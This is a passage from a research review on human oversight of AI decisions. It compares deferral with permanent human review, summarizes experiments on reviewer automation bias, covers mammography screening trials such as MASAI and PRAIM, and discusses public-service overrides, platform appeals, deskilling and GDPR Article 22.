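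GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. When a right and a wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. Across the 16 agents, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

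However, the amount of review needed at one target is a rough measure. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than the equally accurate MiniMax-M3 but needed nearly twice as much review. Agents tend to state only a few percentages, so there are few thresholds to choose from, and Qwen's nearest one overshot the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a clinician.

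These systems are not very reliable. The formula implies that Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of its accepted cases, a selective risk of about 16%. At a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of cases to review.

The comparison between deferral and permanent human review also depends on the assumed 90% reviewer accuracy. Per 1,000 audits, Sonnet 5 with deferral would need 296 reviews and leave 144 errors, while reviewing everything would leave 100. If reviewers were right only 70% of the time, deferral would leave about 203 errors and reviewing everything would leave 300, which is more than the agent makes alone. Chatrath and colleagues report that reviewers must be at least 68% accurate for Sonnet 5 to qualify and 81% for GPT-5.4. They also warn that reviewers' accuracy may change with the threshold, since the cases sent to them are harder than average.

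### What a stored label leaves out

A simulated reviewer that answers with a dataset's stored labels cannot be marked wrong, because the test answers come from the same dataset. *ASPEST* warns that inaccurate or biased answers from real people could affect both the model's predictions and its choice of cases to defer.

Label counts also leave out how long each label takes. McEwen and colleagues describe clear animal calls that an expert confirms in seconds and ambiguous ones that the expert analyzes at length or skips. Query rules tend to pick the ambiguous ones. If a rule needs half as many labels as random sampling but each takes three times as long, the expert works 50% longer.

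A simulated annotator returns stored labels immediately, at any hour. With a budget of 500 labels over ten rounds, *ASPEST* reports total computing times from 18 minutes to 2 hours 48 minutes, or roughly 2 to 17 minutes per round, during which a real annotator would have nothing to label. A simulated annotator also doesn't get tired, so label quality doesn't decline over a run of 30,000 labels.

The model also cannot influence an answer that someone recorded before the model existed. In the clinical audits, however, a reviewer would receive the agent's finished report, including its verdict and supporting citations. Using a fixed 90% means assuming that a convincing but wrong report is as easy to correct as a careless one, which only experiments with real reviewers can test.

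## Controlled experiments with human reviewers

Researchers test how well people review cases by randomly varying what the system shows them, or which cases it sends them, and measuring how often they are right.

### Deferral compared with review of every case

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky compared the two designs on the same task in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). Online participants judged whether statements were true or false, and in some conditions they saw a probability from GPT-4o. In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), the researchers planned to have 2,000 people assess eight statements under each condition for the main comparison.

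In an earlier round they measured *V*(*x*), the share of statements people classify correctly after seeing the AI put the probability of truth at *x*. A well-calibrated AI that decides alone is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), so the AI should decide whenever

$$\max(x,\, 1-x) > V(x)$$

As a hypothetical example, if the AI's confidence is 95% and people who see that confidence are right 88% of the time, the AI should decide. If its confidence is 60% and people are right 70% of the time, a person should decide.

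People who saw the AI's confident predictions were significantly less accurate than those predictions, mostly because they trusted their own impressions too much. In the best design, the AI therefore decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases had a negligible effect on accuracy, but it helped significantly when people had to decide every statement. In the second round, the accuracy of all five designs was within 1.6 percentage points of the forecasts from the first round.

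This result favours deferral over permanent human review, but it depends on good calibration and may soon be out of date. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, the best mix of people and AI would be barely more accurate at this task than the AI alone. Other work, including a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, compares assisted people with people alone or AI alone. But an organisation choosing between deferral and permanent review has to compare the two designs as a whole.

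### What reviewers know about a deferred case

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 paid participants whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The researchers chose 80 photographs that a model had deferred, selecting them so that the model's prediction was right on half. With each photograph, participants saw nothing about the model, a note that it had deferred, its prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

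Reviewers' accuracy was 61.9% with the deferral note alone and 58.4% with no information. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the note made people concentrate harder. Seeing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. Without the deferral note, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the model on photographs it got right, so a correct prediction could help less. They were close to guessing on photographs it got wrong, and easier to sway.

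Uncertain predictions did not harm the fact-checkers in this way. They saw a probability, such as 55%, while Bondi's participants saw a verdict, such as "no animal present". That may explain the difference, although the tasks differ in other ways. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific results to hold for every dataset or level of expertise.

Individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of the wildlife photographs used to design the deferral rule. So a lender that measures its reviewers' accuracy on ordinary files could badly overestimate their accuracy on deferred ones.

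Deferral also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) ran three deferral methods on a set of chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3% of the training images. With 10% of images deferred (90% coverage), the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. In a separate experiment, 226 participants sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Their accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% when half of the images were smooth, but 62% when 90% were.

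Participants may have expected a roughly even split and started to doubt themselves after a long run of "smooth". In an exploratory analysis, people who changed their answer after a longer run were more likely to be wrong in the two lopsided groups, but not in the balanced one. Even if this explanation is wrong, the drop in accuracy is a problem for learning to defer, which treats the reviewer's error rate *e*(*x*) as fixed. Here it rose from 28% to 38% on the same pool of galaxies because the mix had changed. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

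### Advice on every case

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Accuracy was measured against the averaged opinion of five experienced specialists, and the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

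When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions but did not become more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the standard.

Agarwal and colleagues find that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose half of such patients have a condition, and a shadow on the image leads both the radiologist and the AI to estimate a 70% chance of it. Two independent estimates of 70% would justify about 84%, but if both are based on the same shadow, the answer is still 70%. A radiologist who only gave the predictions too little weight would still benefit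 from them, but treating them as independent can make them harmful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most patients should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

People can give a machine's advice too little weight on average and still follow some of its wrong advice. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Bondi and colleagues summarise, radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower than advice labelled as human, although people had written all of it. Clinicians' accuracy still fell when the advice was wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar result for dermatologists.

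Fewer controlled experiments have tested human review of credit decisions. Green and Chen (2019) had participants judge loan applicants and defendants awaiting trial using a risk score. Bondi and colleagues report that the participants were biased and did not properly account for the model's performance, no matter how the researchers presented the score.

### Which errors people miss

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how many errors people catch when they check an AI's answers. In their experiment, 2,784 crowdworkers checked ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". The researchers had written the figures, so they knew which were wrong and why. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as a swapped digit and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of errors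 that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission.

Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other half did, so they missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was about the same (68%, compared with 66%). Participants who had expressed a favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference.

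After the first three tables, four of the remaining seven figures were wrong. In the lender's files only 8% of the model's decisions are wrong, and rare targets are harder to find. Pesenti and colleagues call this the prevalence effect, which researchers have observed in airport security and breast cancer screening. When at most a tenth of images contain a target, people miss more of the targets and spend less time on images that seem to have none. A better model could therefore make each remaining error harder to catch. If the lender's model were wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer would see 99 correct decisions for every mistake.

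The galaxy experiment found the opposite pattern, with more mistakes on the common class. Its participants classified every image rather than searching for a rare target, and they received no feedback on their performance. Reviewing loan files involves both kinds of work, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

Good advice may also make people careless. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment in which Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications. Recruiters given a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those given a low-quality AI or none.

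### Suggested answers in training data

Beck's participants were checking facts, but many labels are matters of judgement, where a suggestion can change what people choose even though no one can call the result an error. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers who tagged quotations from community discussions. Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. In the main experiment, on discussions about vaccination in New York, people working without suggestions chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had picked. When others saw GPT-4's tags first, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how the interface presented them.

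Scoring GPT-4 against the assisted tags also greatly overstated its performance. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided tags and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own tags were the same in both comparisons. The tag for people who based their decision on data appeared on 4 quotations in the unaided set and 19 in the assisted set.

Some of this change could be an improvement, since suggestions can help annotators notice things they overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) reports that a language model correctly found some examples that people had missed. Annotators in that project saw the model's answers only after giving their own, so they could correct omissions while the project kept a set of independent labels.

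A model's suggestion probably sways reviewers most on the cases active learning tends to select. In the wildlife experiment, seeing a prediction increased agreement with the model by about 12 percentage points when participants were unsure of their own answer and by less than 5 when they were confident. Adding annotators would not fix this if they all see the same suggestion. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's unaided errors tended to be random, while errors in labels that started from a machine's suggestion were more systematic.

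People who carry out random audits could be swayed in the same way, so they should decide each case before seeing the model's decision.

### Remedies

Reviewers also seem to do better when they make a judgment before seeing the system's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a large experiment on pretrial risk by Noti and Chen (2023). Participants gave an initial estimate, and the system showed its score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate. Their predictions were better than when the system always showed the score.

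In the experiments that measured time, suggestions saved little or none, so reviewers would have lost little time by judging before seeing them. Schroeder's annotators were no faster with suggestions, and AI predictions slowed the radiologists down by about 4%. However, judging first may add little once an organisation uses deferral. In the fact-checking study, formally combining people's own estimates with the AI's was negligibly better than the best deferral design.

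According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For the emissions tables, an explanation that pointed to the cell a figure came from would let a reviewer check the figure quickly. It would probably help less with the errors people missed most often, where the figure was in the table but the rules excluded it.

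Managers can also plant known errors among the files. This makes errors less rare but gives reviewers more work. To raise the share of wrong decisions from 8% to 20%, the lender would have to add 1,500 files with planted errors to its 10,000 files. Managers can also use planted errors to measure how many errors reviewers catch, and about 380 would be enough to estimate a rate near 55% to within five points. But if the planted errors were all swapped digits, the lender might conclude that its reviewers catch 82% of errors when they catch only 31% of those involving rules.

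It is less clear that planted errors make people more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. But when Beck and colleagues gave half of their participants three wrong figures at the start and the other half three correct ones, the two groups caught about the same share of later errors. The experiment did not test the effect of telling reviewers which errors they missed.

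Agarwal's radiologists had been trained to use the AI. They had read about its performance, studied 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test, but they still combined its predictions badly with their own. The training may have helped somewhat, since everyone received it and there was no untrained group for comparison. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, Moehring proposes two remedies that have not yet been tested: teaching people to reason about probabilities, or building AI tools that look at information people are not already using.

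The evidence for limiting caseloads is indirect, because none of these experiments varied how many cases a reviewer handled in a day. Beck and colleagues cite a finding that people follow a machine's suggestion more closely when they have little time. In their own experiment, participants who spent longer on the task were more accurate, after adjusting for age, attitudes and other differences, but they may simply have been more conscientious. Pesenti and colleagues saw no decline in accuracy over 150 galaxies. This gives little support for limiting the number of cases rather than setting a minimum time for each, but 150 quick judgements are much less tiring than a day of loan files.

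### The break-even point for the lender

The invented lender's model makes 800 errors in 10,000 decisions. Let *d* be the share of these that permanent reviewers catch and *r* the share of the 9,200 correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. Permanent review then leaves 800(1 − *d*) + 9,200*r* errors. Deferral leaves 400 + 1,000*e*, where *e* is now the reviewers' average error rate on the deferred cases. Permanent review does better when

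$$d > 0.5 + 11.5\,r - 1.25\,e$$

With *r* = 1% and *e* = 5%, as in the original example, the reviewers have to catch just over 55% of the model's errors. The experiments give these rates for comparison:

| Task | Share of the AI's errors on which people were right |
|---|---|
| Emissions figures, swapped digit or similar (Beck and colleagues) | 82% |
| Emissions figures, wrong cell | about 77% |
| Emissions figures, misapplied rule | 31% |
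| Wildlife photographs, prediction only (Bondi and colleagues) | 42% |
| Wildlife photographs, other three conditions | 51% |

If the lender's errors were a mix of swapped digits and misapplied rules, and reviewers caught them at Beck's rates, permanent review would be the better design only if misapplied rules made up about half of the errors or fewer. Loan officers know their rules better than the crowdworkers knew the emissions rules, so they might catch more. But the errors would be much rarer than in Beck's tables, which could lower the share they catch. The model was unsure about all of the wildlife photographs, and people may find it easier to spot the errors it makes on clear cases.

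Wrongful reversals could matter more than missed errors. Each extra percentage point of *r* raises the required detection rate by 11.5 points, and once *r* exceeds about 4.9%, permanent review loses even if reviewers catch every error. In the wildlife experiment, participants who saw only the prediction were wrong on roughly a quarter of the photographs the model had classified correctly. For one emissions table, 79% of Beck's participants rejected a correct figure because they did not know a technical distinction. Reviewers would presumably make far fewer wrongful reversals on routine loan decisions, but their rate across all loan decisions would have to stay below one in 20.

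The estimate for deferral is just as uncertain. Even in the best condition, Bondi's participants were wrong on 38% of deferred photographs. At that rate, deferral would only reduce the lender's errors from 800 to 780. Permanent review could match that by catching about 14% of the model's errors, if *r* stayed at 1%. But *r* would probably be higher, because people who do this badly on hard cases are likely to reverse some correct decisions too. Before choosing a design, the lender should measure all three rates with its own staff and files.

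### Paid tasks and daily work

Most of these participants were crowdworkers doing an unfamiliar task for a small payment. A 2025 review of experiments on AI explanations, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggests that such conditions exaggerate automation bias. It counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did a task from their own field, and the studies that found the bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. The review suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check the AI properly. Beck's £0.75 bonus did not make people more accurate, but it is a much weaker incentive than keeping a job.

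The radiology experiment most resembles ordinary work. Participants read real X-rays remotely, as many radiologists do, and were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. But these were past cases, so mistakes would not harm patients or be held against the radiologists who made them.

Short experiments may also underestimate automation bias, because reliance on a system can grow with use. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people came to rely more on AI assistance that gave them direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. He gives no figures. A session of ten tables or 80 photographs leaves little time for this reliance to develop.

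## Trials and monitoring of systems in use

Breast-screening programmes have tested parts of these designs on current patients and followed the women long enough to count some of the cancers that screening missed. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although nearly all are normal. Radiologists are in short supply, so the programmes want to know which readings they can safely drop.

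### A risk score that assigns the second reader

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. A commercial system gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms received each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, they read the images first without the system's marks on suspicious areas, then with them. They had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms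 to read.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

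| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |

With AI support, radiologists found 76 more cancers (a 29% increase) while doing 44% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women, so there were only seven more false alarms.

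The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, because a programme can raise its detection rate by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The rate in that group was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction, but the trial only establishes that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have appeared at the next screening round, and some might never have caused symptoms.

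The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of allocating second readers by risk. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader adds 0.44 detected cancers per 1,000 women, or about 23 in a group of this size. Removing second readings is unlikely to raise detection by itself. The gain probably came from the marks, the scores and the instruction to recall, while the allocation rule saved the time without losing much of the second reader's benefit.

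All the radiologists worked at one unit and used one make of mammography machine, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. A programme with less experienced staff might lose more by dropping the second reader.

### Normal tags and a safety net

Germany's PRAIM study tested a system that makes predictions only for the mammograms it rates least or most suspicious. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The system, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged the least suspicious 57% of mammograms as normal and prepared an alert, called the safety net, for the most suspicious 1.5%.

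A radiologist first read a safety-net case without help. If the radiologist judged it unsuspicious, an alert showed the location of the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert. This order follows advice, based on laboratory experiments, to have people judge before they see the machine's answer.

In the AI group, at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. It displayed 2,233 alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would have missed these cancers without the alerts. This may be a slight overstatement, because in more than half of the AI group only one radiologist used the viewer, and the other might have noticed some of the cancers anyway. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

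PRAIM was not randomised, and the radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted. This moved cancers into the control group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan, and gave the most weight to examinations about equally likely to end up in either group, given the tag and the pair of readers.

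| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection, to 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and turns a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. A check with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no difference, which supports the method, but the evidence is still weaker than a randomised trial would provide. Vara employees, including co-founder and chief technology officer Stefan Bunk, also took part in the research.

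### What people found in the scans tagged as normal

In both studies a radiologist read every mammogram, including those the AI rated safest. The studies are therefore better evidence for using a model to allocate human attention than for using one to replace it. PRAIM also provides rare evidence of what permanent human review adds on cases a model would otherwise decide alone, because radiologists read the scans the AI tagged as normal.

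The AI group contained 154,891 scans tagged as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women with these scans and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Among women with other scans, they found about one cancer for every six recalls. Readings of normal-tagged scans averaged 39 seconds, so reading each scan twice would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists could do with the time, and on how the programme weighs a missed cancer against the anxiety and tests that a false alarm causes.

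Readers may also have been less alert on scans tagged as normal. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 of these scans in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. The difference is consistent with automation bias, but it is based on 20 and 25 cancers in groups that were not comparable. Readers in the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of these women, which would be unlikely if they were simply accepting the tag.

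Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the normal tag had been final. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did in the study. They might read them differently, because removing more than half of the normal scans would change the mix of cases, and the galaxy experiment showed that the mix alone can change accuracy.

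The programme would also lose most of its information about the model's misses. Across both groups, radiologists found one cancer per 5,800 normal-tagged scans, so a random audit would have to cover about that many to find one on average. An audit of 300 scans that found no cancer would only support an upper limit of 1% on the cancer rate in normal-tagged scans, which is higher than the rate among all the women screened. Interval cancers would reveal some misses, but PRAIM's follow-up takes two to three years.

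Removing the 59% of scans tagged normal in the AI group would save about 46% of reading time, because the remaining scans took longer to read, at 67 seconds on average. Screening is also only part of a radiologist's job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that replacing one of the two readers in Norway with AI would halve the work of reading mammograms but have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload.

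### Deferral tested on past scans

Before PRAIM, Leibig and colleagues tested full deferral on stored mammograms, using the radiologist's answer already on file for each deferred scan. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports these results:

| | AI alone | Average radiologist alone | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers correctly flagged (sensitivity) | 84.6% | 87.2% | 89.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.3% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

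Radiologists and the AI together did better than either alone, and the AI alone did worst. The AI could have cleared 63% of scans in one dataset. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, found that automatic clearing removed 20% to 70% of scans, depending on the study.

CoDoC, a system that Google researchers described in 2023, uses past cases to learn the confidence levels at which the AI is more reliable than clinicians. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on stored UK mammograms and found that it reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

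Researchers using stored mammograms, however, may not know whether a woman had cancer if only the AI finds her scan suspicious, because she was never recalled. The radiologists' recorded readings also come from lists that included thousands of easy scans, whereas deferral would send them only the harder ones. PRAIM avoided the first problem because radiologists acted on the AI's alerts. It could not show how well they read when given only the harder scans, because the easy ones stayed on their lists.

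### Systems that decide some cases alone

Regulators have nevertheless allowed some products to make decisions without a clinician. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. A primary care clinic takes the photographs, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. In the trial behind the authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) compared the system's answers with those of an expert reading centre for 819 patients. It detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The comparison measured only the accuracy of the answers, so it cannot show whether patients kept more of their sight.

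For chest X-rays, the European approach has been to let software report the clearly normal ones. In 2022 Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained a CE mark, which allows sale in the EU, for a product that does this. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews studies of this use. The software handled more than 40% of X-rays alone when they came from an ordinary population, and 54.8% in a study of over half a million X-rays. Its average sensitivity was 97.8%, so it would clear about 22 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays without a radiologist seeing them. Radiologists would not catch all 22 either, since their sensitivity ranges from 53.6% to 95.5% in the review, depending on their experience and the disease.

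Mammography followed in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, Vara's certificate covers what the company calls autonomous triage in organised breast screening. The software can report clearly normal scans by itself, and at least one radiologist reads all remaining scans. This is selective prediction with a one-sided rule, since the model can clear a woman but cannot recall her.

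Vara cites PRAIM as an important part of the evidence for the certificate. But radiologists in PRAIM could overrule every normal tag, so the study did not test the arrangement that the certificate allows. Vara also relies on a monitoring system that tracks changes in mammography machines and daily performance signals at each site. If the signals leave their set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every scan. The system should detect a new scanner or a sudden jump in the share of scans cleared. A slow rise in missed cancers would be harder to detect, because those cancers come to light months or years later. The fallback also requires the site to still have enough radiologists to read every scan at short notice.

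Even with certification, Vara expects any rollout to depend on national guidelines. The newest large trial is testing a smaller change. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 700,000 women at 30 sites in which AI replaces the second reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, a completed Swedish study, AI and radiologists read the same mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval from no difference to 9% more), while AI alone found 2% fewer (from 7% fewer to 4% more). AI alone may therefore be about as good at finding cancers as two radiologists. But radiologists also read these women's mammograms, so the result for AI alone is again calculated for a process that no patient went through.

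### Overrides in public services

A hospital can eventually check most screening decisions against a diagnosis. Welfare and employment offices seldom have such a clear outcome to check against, and their records mostly show how often staff depart from the system's recommendation.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child maltreatment decide which reports to investigate, and a model gives them a risk score. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some calls, which created a natural experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

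These were experienced staff making real decisions, and they did better than results from most laboratory participants would suggest. They had also spoken to the caller and could look at the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the case. Miscalculated inputs may be easier to spot this way than a model's mistakes on correct inputs. The corrected score was still only a prediction, so the study can show that staff resisted faulty scores but not that the children were better off.

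The record from job centres in Poland is less encouraging. From 2014, a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get, and staff could change the result. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, found that staff changed fewer than one in 100 profiles. If the invented lender's reviewers changed 1% of decisions, they could correct at most 100 of the model's 800 errors. But nobody knows how many of the Polish profiles were wrong, so the low rate alone doesn't prove that staff were careless.

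A higher override rate does not prove that reviewers improve decisions. In the original example, the lender's reviewers override 412 cases, catching 320 errors and wrongly reversing 92 correct decisions. A second team could also override 412 cases but catch only 80 errors and wrongly reverse 332 correct decisions. The model alone makes 800 errors, which the first team reduces to 572 and the second increases to 1,052. To tell the teams apart, the lender needs the right answers for a sample of cases, including some that nobody overrode.

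### Appeals on online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how many users complain about moderation decisions and how often they reverse those decisions. Large platforms must also publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. These reports cover far more decisions than any experiment, but reversal rates are easy to misread.

In an invented example, software removes 10,000 posts, 500 users appeal, and reviewers restore 150 of the posts. The reviewers have reversed 30% of the appealed removals, which is 1.5% of all removals. If they judged every appeal correctly, the software was wrong about at least 150 posts and possibly as many as 9,650, because nobody has checked the 9,500 removals that went unchallenged. People who are sure they did nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share of mistaken removals is probably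 well below 30%. The reversal rate also doesn't measure how many harmful posts the software left up.

An appeal also comes after the decision, so it is a switch in Baum and Laux's terms and can only correct an error that someone notices. An applicant who is refused has an incentive to look for an error, but a woman whose mammogram the software wrongly clears has no reason to complain until she has symptoms.

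A random audit avoids this selection. If the platform rechecked 300 of the 9,500 unchallenged removals and found nine mistakes, it could estimate about 285 mistakes among them, and about 435 among all removals. The auditors would have to apply the rules consistently. Inconsistency also makes platforms' published accuracy figures hard to compare, because each platform decides what counts as an error.

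### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers who work with a model for months may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds that colonoscopy is also one of the two fields with the strongest evidence that AI assistance helps with image-based tasks.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors began using an AI system that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy, but still performed some colonoscopies without it. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The difference was six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

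Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall is unlikely to reflect poor training. But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Critics pointed out that the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier or more tired doctors may find fewer growths for that reason alone. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex would not remove. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, although doctors could quickly get used to waiting for a highlight on the screen.

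A stronger test of whether doctors lose skill by working with AI would randomly assign some of them to use it for several months, keep everyone's caseload the same, and then have both groups work without it. Until someone runs such a trial, loss of skill is a plausible risk of uncertain size. PRAIM cannot show whether it happens in breast screening, because its data come from radiologists who were still learning to use the system.

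Reviewers risk losing different skills under the two designs. Under permanent review, they keep practising on every case, but with the model's answer available. Under deferral, they practise without the model's answer if the organisation withholds it, but they stop seeing ordinary cases. Either loss of skill would matter most when a monitor like Vara's sends all the scans back to people. A programme could guard against it by having radiologists regularly read some scans without AI, including ones the software would clear. These readings would also supply cases for a random audit.

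### The missing field evidence on active learning

There appears to be no published field study in which an organisation used active learning to choose which cases to label for a model deciding credit, medical screening, welfare or employment cases, and then measured what happened to the people affected. The argument for using it in these fields therefore rests on theory and on benchmarks with simulated reviewers.

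The screening studies show how a trial of active learning might start, and why it would be hard to run. Eisemann and colleagues report that Vara trained its models on more than two million images, using labels from radiologists' reports, biopsies and the results of later screenings. Vara updated the models three times during PRAIM without using data from the study. In a trial, a programme would have to ask radiologists to label some scans chosen for their value as training data, retrain the model on those labels, and randomly assign later patients to the old model or the new one. It would also have to wait for interval cancers to appear, and the developers might replace both models before then.

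## What laws and courts require of the human in a decision

Laws and judgments establish what an organisation must do, but they are not evidence that doing it improves decisions. Reviewers who miss most of a model's errors could still comply with a rule that requires them to examine every file. Some rules require a person to take part before a decision takes effect, while others require only that someone can intervene, or that the applicant can ask for a review afterwards.

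### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the law's introductory notes is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects.

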